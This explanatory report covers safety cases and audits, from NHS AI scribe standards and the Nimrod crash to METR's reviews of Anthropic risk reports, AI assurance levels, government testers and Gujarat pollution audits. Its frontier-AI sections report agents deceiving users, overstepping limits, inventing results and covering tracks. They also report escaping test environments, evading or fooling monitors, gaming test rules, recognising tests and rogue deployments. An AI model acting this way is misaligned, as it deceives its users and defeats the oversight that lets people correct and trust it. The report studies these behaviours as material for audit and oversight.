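Errors of this kind already reach patients' records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports findings by the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England about AI scribes, which turn spoken consultations into notes. When an error reaches the record, either the person who was supposed to check the draft missed it or nobody checked.

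### One standard for the maker, one for the hospital

In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and a second standard, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that deploy it. A manufacturer must manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. For AI note-taking tools, NHS England tells a hospital to ask for the supplier's DCB0129 safety case and then write its own under DCB0160, with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. The hospital should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These requirements also apply to pilots.

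The discharge tool depends heavily on these two standards because medical device law does not cover it. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator, gives almost exactly this tool as an example of a product that is not a medical device. The example drafts a discharge summary from existing information for a clinician to review. A tool that decided on follow-up tests and ordered them would be a device. Whether a product is a device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and marketing counts as evidence of that purpose. Advertising that a scribe "guides diagnosis" can therefore make it a device, even if an identical scribe is not one.

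In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools interpret and prioritise what they hear as well as transcribing it. It adds that suppliers previously had to register as makers of the lowest class of device to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. The objection seems particularly strong for discharge summaries, since deciding what a GP doesn't need to know is a clinical judgement. A doctor's review is supposed to supply that judgement, so the safety case depends even more on the third sub-claim.

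NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* calls these standards mandatory, but its supporting information explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers said the standards lacked provisions on AI and adequate means of enforcement.

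Compliance may also be poor. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cites research finding that, in a typical NHS trust, three in four digital tools that influence care do not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. That figure is second-hand and covers far more than AI. The NHS list of scribe suppliers gives a hospital little extra assurance, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only makes preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

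NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter to hospital leaders, leaves the responsibility with them. It tells boards to obtain contractual rights to audit suppliers and to manage changes, including when the AI model is updated. Without such rights, a hospital's safety case could describe an outdated version of the tool.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe low in the fuselage, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

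Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists what was wrong with this one:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fires protected the area | The area had neither |
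| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the pipe | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

People who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected much of this, but hardly anyone at their base knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

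BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The Review's executive summary blames the company for deliberately concealing from its customer, at the handover meetings, how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team, which had not read the reports carefully, later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the exercise to paperwork. The Review also blames years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, where financial targets had displaced airworthiness as a priority.

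Belief in the imaginary fire-suppression system may have done further damage by giving people less reason to keep thinking about fire. The claim "A doctor reviews every draft" in the hospital's safety case could have the same effect if nobody has checked how doctors actually review drafts.

### Looking for faults

People who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. Nancy Leveson made this objection to safety cases in 2011, and Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", often written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft.

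Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases invaluable and proposed to reform them. They would become "risk cases", meaning arguments that particular risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe. They would be short, and the armed services would write them in-house, with front-line crews and engineers taking a major part. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, adds that a case needs a critic with the skill to challenge its assumptions, and that such critics are often missing. These remedies are slightly in tension. The ward staff know most about how the discharge tool is used but may also be the most eager to keep it, so the hospital needs a critic who does not work on the ward.

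NHS England plans to publish templates for hazard logs and safety cases. Hospitals with few specialists will welcome them, but Kelly warned that when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, their writers may have stopped thinking. A template is more likely to include a question about whether doctors review the drafts than one about the only ward with paper drug charts.

It is still uncertain whether safety cases improve safety, and another school of thought prefers detailed standards for each industry. Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence of benefits, and most of it came from anecdotes and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. They point out that the effectiveness of most other safety activities is also unsettled, because it is very hard to measure. They add that few safety cases are public and there is little funding to study them. These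 are fair reasons for the lack of evidence, but they would apply equally to a method that didn't work.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Google DeepMind has produced a safety case for frontier AI based on inability, the claim that a model cannot do a certain kind of harm. It reasons that a model would need stealth (the ability to act unnoticed) and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to cause serious harm covertly, so a model cannot cause this harm if tests show that it lacks these abilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines the same type of argument for cyberattacks, where the claim is that a model is not capable enough to help an attacker.

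*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds the Google DeepMind case into a larger one for a deployment at a company called RobotCorp, and lists the defeaters for each part. Two of them concern the evidence of inability:

- Comparing the model with humans may understate the risk, because an AI might use strategies that no human would.
- Two of the claims rest on the same method of testing the model on stand-in tasks. Suppose each of two supports for a conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, both are wrong 1% of the time, but if one flaw in a shared method would ruin both, the chance could be close to 10%.

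The claim that a model lacks situational awareness has also become harder to support. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models, described earlier, the newer model was much better at identifying tests when asked. Recognising tests is only one part of situational awareness, but it can complicate an argument that relies on test results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

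Many of the listed defeaters would invalidate a case that relied only on the model's inability to do harm. The larger case is presented as surviving them because it relies heavily on control, the claim that RobotCorp's oversight and other safeguards would stop the model even if it could do harm. This shifts much of the burden of proof from the developer to the deployer, as in the hospital. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which approaches frontier AI from safety engineering, notes that these systems are safety-critical in some deployments. A developer's case for a general-purpose model cannot describe all of those deployments, so it can be at most one part of each deployer's own case.

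Some of the defeaters remain unresolved, and the 2026 paper says this should not count as evidence that the case will fail. That is reasonable, since a case is more useful when it lists its open doubts. But BAE's reports also marked the Nimrod's fire hazard as open. The list protects people only if someone reads it and has the power to stop the deployment until the serious doubts are resolved.

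## What an AI audit examines and how sure it can be

The independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft signed off its safety case without reading the supporting reports. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what the auditors examined themselves and what they accepted without checking.

### An audit from start to finish

On 20 August 2025 the AI developer Anthropic gave a draft report on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. Anthropic argued in the draft that there was a very low risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the examination in unusual detail. Brundage and colleagues count this examination among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels,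 though three members of that group work at METR.

An audit starts by defining its scope, which is the systems, harms and period it will cover. METR looked only at sabotage. It did not examine whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon, because Anthropic's report did not cover that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope during an audit, because under a narrow scope a company can formally meet its commitments while serious risks go unexamined.

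The auditors then need criteria. They can hold a company to its own policies, the law or industry practice, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set for frontier AI. For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. These questions are sensible, but two competent reviewers could answer them differently.

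Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, sample data from its tests and another Anthropic team's critique of the report. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately doing badly on a test. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they could not see, as financial auditors do.

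An auditor should ideally choose the test methods, set the measure of success before seeing any results, and check that the tested system is the one customers use. METR relied here on tests of Claude models that it had run earlier for other purposes. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on METR's own collection of AI misbehaviour, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the examples did not match what the software monitors for.

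Interviews and records let auditors compare what a company says with what it does. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

METR learned more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because monitors read that reasoning, and a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave things out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone lying. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's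 figures, including its estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown.

Auditors then grade their findings and show the company a draft, so that it can correct factual errors and supply evidence they missed. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Much of the drop came from improvements to Anthropic's report, a good result. But someone who reads only the final version can't tell whether a mistake was corrected or the company talked the auditor out of an objection. Brundage and colleagues want the company's responses and the auditors' replies put on record. Better still, for a later Anthropic report, METR published its reviews of both the original draft and the revised one.

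The audit report should state the audit's scope and anything left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and what the company ought to fix. In the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, the board and senior executives receive the full report, and the public may get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was low. It also checked the passages Anthropic had blacked out and confirmed that the public version marked each one and gave an accurate reason for it.

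### When a finding lapses

Even an accurate audit finding soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and that it lapse automatically when one of these changes materially. A fixed end date would be simpler, but it would leave the finding in force even if the developer replaced the model the day after the audit.

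Some of the conditions lie outside the audited company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, objects that Anthropic's list omits the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. A rival with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage. If such a rival began using Claude at scale, part of Anthropic's argument would weaken even though neither the model nor Anthropic had changed, and nobody would know to check for this unless the condition was written down.

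Some audit findings also go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring live behaviour and settings automatically. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a material change, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every edit to a system prompt voided a report, few reports would last a week, but voiding reports only when the model is replaced would miss changes like the prompt edit that made Grok talk about South Africa.

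### An application, a model or a company

An audit of one application, such as the refund agent or the hospital's discharge tool, can cover the permissions, data and staff that determine much of the harm it could cause. Its auditors will rarely see how the developer trained the model, so they can miss a weakness shared by every deployment of that model.

An audit of a model may find a weakness in the model and miss everything the deployer added. On 12 March, METR (2026) announced that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Six weeks later, an agent reportedly running on the same model deleted PocketOS's database. The loss of a rental company's database does not make the review wrong, because the review was about a different kind of catastrophe. But a small business that read the review as a general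 assurance would have been badly misled.

Auditors must also decide which version of a model to test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo argues that a tendency to scheme may appear partway through training but no longer be visible by release, either because training removed it or because the model learned not to show it. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data and the developer's response to any warning signs. In one of its experiments, on a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time in one scenario, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Such tendencies can therefore change a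 lot during training, but this one grew, so a test of the last version would have caught it.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole company, and describe how a narrower audit can reach a true finding and still mislead:

- A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools. The auditors may examine the best-behaved public product while an internal one has far wider permissions.
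- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in pieces when software has it perform a long chain of steps.
- A company may guard its public service well and its stored model weights badly. Whoever steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model without the safeguards.

One proposal would have auditors examine a developer's governance and computing hardware as well as its models. If the developer cannot account for a large share of its computing power, it may be training a model the auditors don't know about, or it may not know what its staff are doing.

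Auditors of a company may learn a great deal about how it makes decisions but very little about what happens in any particular hospital or shop that uses its AI. Brundage and colleagues accept that risky deployments need separate assessments. Auditors also need to see actual decisions as well as the documents that describe them, because governance is the easiest thing to audit from documents alone, and a firm can have an impressive release policy that its engineers routinely skip.

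The proposed audits cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud; unintended behaviour, such as deleting important files; information security failures; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. Every entry fitted a category, apart from cases without very significant harm and cases involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is only moderate support for the list, because a database of incidents will record few harms that build up slowly. The framework deliberately excludes some of these harms, including the gradual loss of human skills.

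### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels. The level describes how sure the auditors can be of their conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at the highest level could establish beyond serious doubt that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

An AI audit depends heavily on the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets the auditor examine some of the system's internals, and white-box access lets them examine all of them.

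| Level | Access | Taken on trust | What auditors could conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of black-box testing on several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" | Possible now |
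| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box testing; samples of logs, full safety cases, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | The company's own tests give the reported results, and it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
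| AAL-4, very high | Constant; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to its limits even if it was trying to evade them | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to fool them. At AAL-3 they should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes the company will cheat wherever it can. Brundage and colleagues envision using it to check, for example, an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

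Sampling illustrates why the assurance from AAL-2 is limited. Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions last year and skipped its safety checks in ten of them. Auditors who pick 20 decisions at random have about a one in three chance of seeing none of the ten. If they examine 60, the chance falls to roughly 3%. But if the company chooses which files to show them, or keeps some releases off the list, a larger sample may not help at all. An auditor at the higher levels therefore has to establish that the list is complete, which is much harder than checking the items on it. Some failures would also leave no decision record to sample, such as someone carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

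Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. An audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a developer that brings in $500 million. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Frontier developers here are those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

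The scheme's main merit is that it makes auditors state what they took on trust, but it is still preliminary. Each level combines duration, access, methods and the auditors' independence, and real audits will often be strong on some of these and weak on others. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. A company that advertises passing a "frontier AI audit" at that level could give customers much more confidence than the work supports.

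### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same black-box access as any customer. They tested a system once, and companies then often updated it without giving them access to reassess the risk. Developers took part voluntarily, under individually negotiated contracts with confidential terms, and sometimes did not name their evaluators. The assessments focused on what models could do and, increasingly, on how they tended to behave, with little attention to risk management, safety culture or the controls around a product.

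In better examples, government institutes in Britain and the United States had seen written reasoning and internal documents unavailable to ordinary testers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's models.

### Anthropic's risk reports in 2026

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report from 11 February to 12 March. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages hidden from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two main objections to the argument for it.

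One of METR's two objections concerned Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's intentions. The tests used artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not examined in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also listed misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and said it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from them. Its other objection was that the evidence that the model lacked the skill for serious sabotage came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR recommended proper tests of the model's limits, and monitoring of nearly all internal use of Anthropic's coding agent instead of 10%.

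METR (2026) was harsher in May about another Anthropic report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

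In both reviews, METR drew confidence from the fact that Opus 4.6 had been publicly available without disaster. That is legitimate evidence about the model, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model. A review that depends on such evidence can inform the public about whether the decision turned out well, but it cannot replace a check made before release.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the sabotage review. It did not, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded to reveal less. METR says it wants to limit future companies to redacting sensitive material, which seems the least a reader should expect. If a company can suppress an unfavorable review, the public learns less from the favorable ones. A company can also go without a review, since it has no general duty to have one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's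 August report, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to ask for an external review and had not done so.

### Inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the AI agents that developers use on their own work, which public testing cannot reach. According to the *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how staff used them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

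METR concluded that the AI systems plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover tracks among them. METR drew the cases from published documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. The cases show what kinds of incidents happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed or how many incidents went unnoticed.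 METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no egregious action aimed at gaining long-term power.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a running list of incidents involving AI agents. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if it had been switched on.

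A METR researcher tested the monitors themselves by spending weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the researcher planned in private notes that the monitors couldn't read, whereas a current model has to do its hard thinking in written reasoning. If the monitors had been able to read the notes, they would have caught the scheme almost at once. The reassurance therefore depends on models continuing to reason where monitors can read it, and the test provides little evidence about monitoring at the other three companies.

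Like AAL-2, this work looks at how a company uses AI internally, and METR thinks regular assessments of this kind are more promising than examining each model at launch. But the assessors still took important facts on trust. For example, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic initially answered a similar question wrongly in 2025. Even a company that reports its intentions honestly can be wrong about the effects of its training.

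METR's forecast soon looked reasonable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise its own models were responsible. METR's conclusion applied to companies that were already investigating, and a reader who overlooked that condition would have expected OpenAI to notice sooner.

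### Testing without seeing the questions

Technical obstacles to auditors' access have started to shrink. A tester who sends questions to a developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer, who could then train its model to pass. The developer could instead give the tester the model's weights, but this almost never happens. In August 2026, Google and AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, tried a way to avoid both disclosures. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, had reported AVERI's launch by Miles Brundage in January.

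AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the hardware confirmed that the approved code was running. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined, whose software managed the process, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the weights, and that Google could not see the testers' prompts or the model's responses. Google DeepMind (2026) expects the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators.

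The protection was incomplete because AVERI still had to trust Google on two points. MINT Research notes that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services sign the certificate of what ran. The pilot also used Flash-Lite, a small model that fits on one chip. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned about the method but nothing about Gemini. Still, the encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review, which should get cheaper with practice.

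### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It tests models before and after release, and the UK government says developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

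The institute's recent work on cybersecurity tests shows that a test result can need a lot of checking. A model has to find a hidden string of text by a permitted route, but all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one study sometimes tried to get around the rules. The Decoder reports that the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An examiner who counted only the strings found could mistake a forbidden shortcut for hacking skill.

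Government testers can also cause incidents. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that it had found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 test runs it reviewed, which covered seven models, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. In the worst case, a model with internet access and no misuse filters tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks on software that others depend on more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

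In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is responsible for testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This deep access to a model lets officials see what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, but it does not amount to an audit of the company.

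### Private auditors or government examiners

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that few governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the industry. They also think it is unwise to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. In their plan, a public body would set minimum standards of competence and independence, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, much as regulators supervise the accountants who audit listed companies.

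Events since January support parts of this. METR, a non-profit, produced a broader study of internal AI agents than any the two governments have published, and published its disagreements with Anthropic point by point. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, which shows how politics can shape a government tester. An elected government is entitled to do that, but a customer abroad might reasonably want an examiner whose priorities do not depend on an election.

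The case for government examiners is strongest where private auditors lack powers or knowledge. METR saw what four companies agreed to show it, and one of them could have blocked its review. A government can pass a law to compel access. Its examiners can also hold security clearances and compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons, which no private firm should collect for itself. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for these reasons. But the American institute currently also works by agreement with the companies, so this advantage is still mostly potential.

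It seems best for government specialists to run the tests that involve national security and for private auditors to do the rest, with a legal right to the records they need. Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028. The weak point is government supervision of the auditors, because governments that cannot hire enough experts to examine AI companies may also struggle to recognise a poor audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about regulators who defer too much to industry. However, supervision needs fewer people than examining every company. The supervisor could, for instance, have a second team repeat a sample of audits with the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

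## Who pays and checks the auditors

An audited company usually chooses its auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. An auditor that reports a real problem can therefore lose income. It can keep the client without outright lying, by accepting a narrow scope or describing a serious problem as minor. The company doesn't have to ask for this if it can choose an auditor known to be lenient, and stricter auditors then lose business.

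Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer some evidence that it matters who pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. But two agencies can differ in many other ways, so Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits in India.

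### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not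 taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
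- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

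Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Their estimates imply these shares of readings above the legal limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 15.5% | 44.3% | 28.8 points |
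| New system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the back-checks found. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Auditors under the old system also favoured numbers that would not attract attention. They reported 73% of their readings for particulates (dust and soot) as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Some misreporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

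Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. A shortage of honest or competent auditors therefore does not explain the difference.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit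 barely rose.

The regulator's habits probably explain why. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences. Each year, about three plants in ten filed no audit, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants.

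### Why the parts are hard to separate

The sample was too small to test each of the four parts alone, so the researchers introduced them as a package. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

The parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with a fixed fee and occasional back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. A higher fee without back-checks might have raised auditors' incomes without improving their audits.

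Two findings from outside the randomised comparison suggest that money and scrutiny each mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Reported pollution at the new-system plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at old-system plants too, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those as well.

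Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors to plants at random and that plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, academic experts also recheck the auditors' work. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions, since the regulator had helped with the study from the start and even industry and the auditors agreed that the old system was failing.

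Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

Enron, a large American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services. *Making environmental audits honest*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, counts such auditors among those more loyal to the firms they examine than to the public. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a great deal to lose. It stopped auditing public companies in 2002, so the risk to its reputation was real but had not been enough to prevent the failure.

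The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body decides who may audit listed companies, inspects audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricts what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies also continued to pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remained, although auditors were now supervised.
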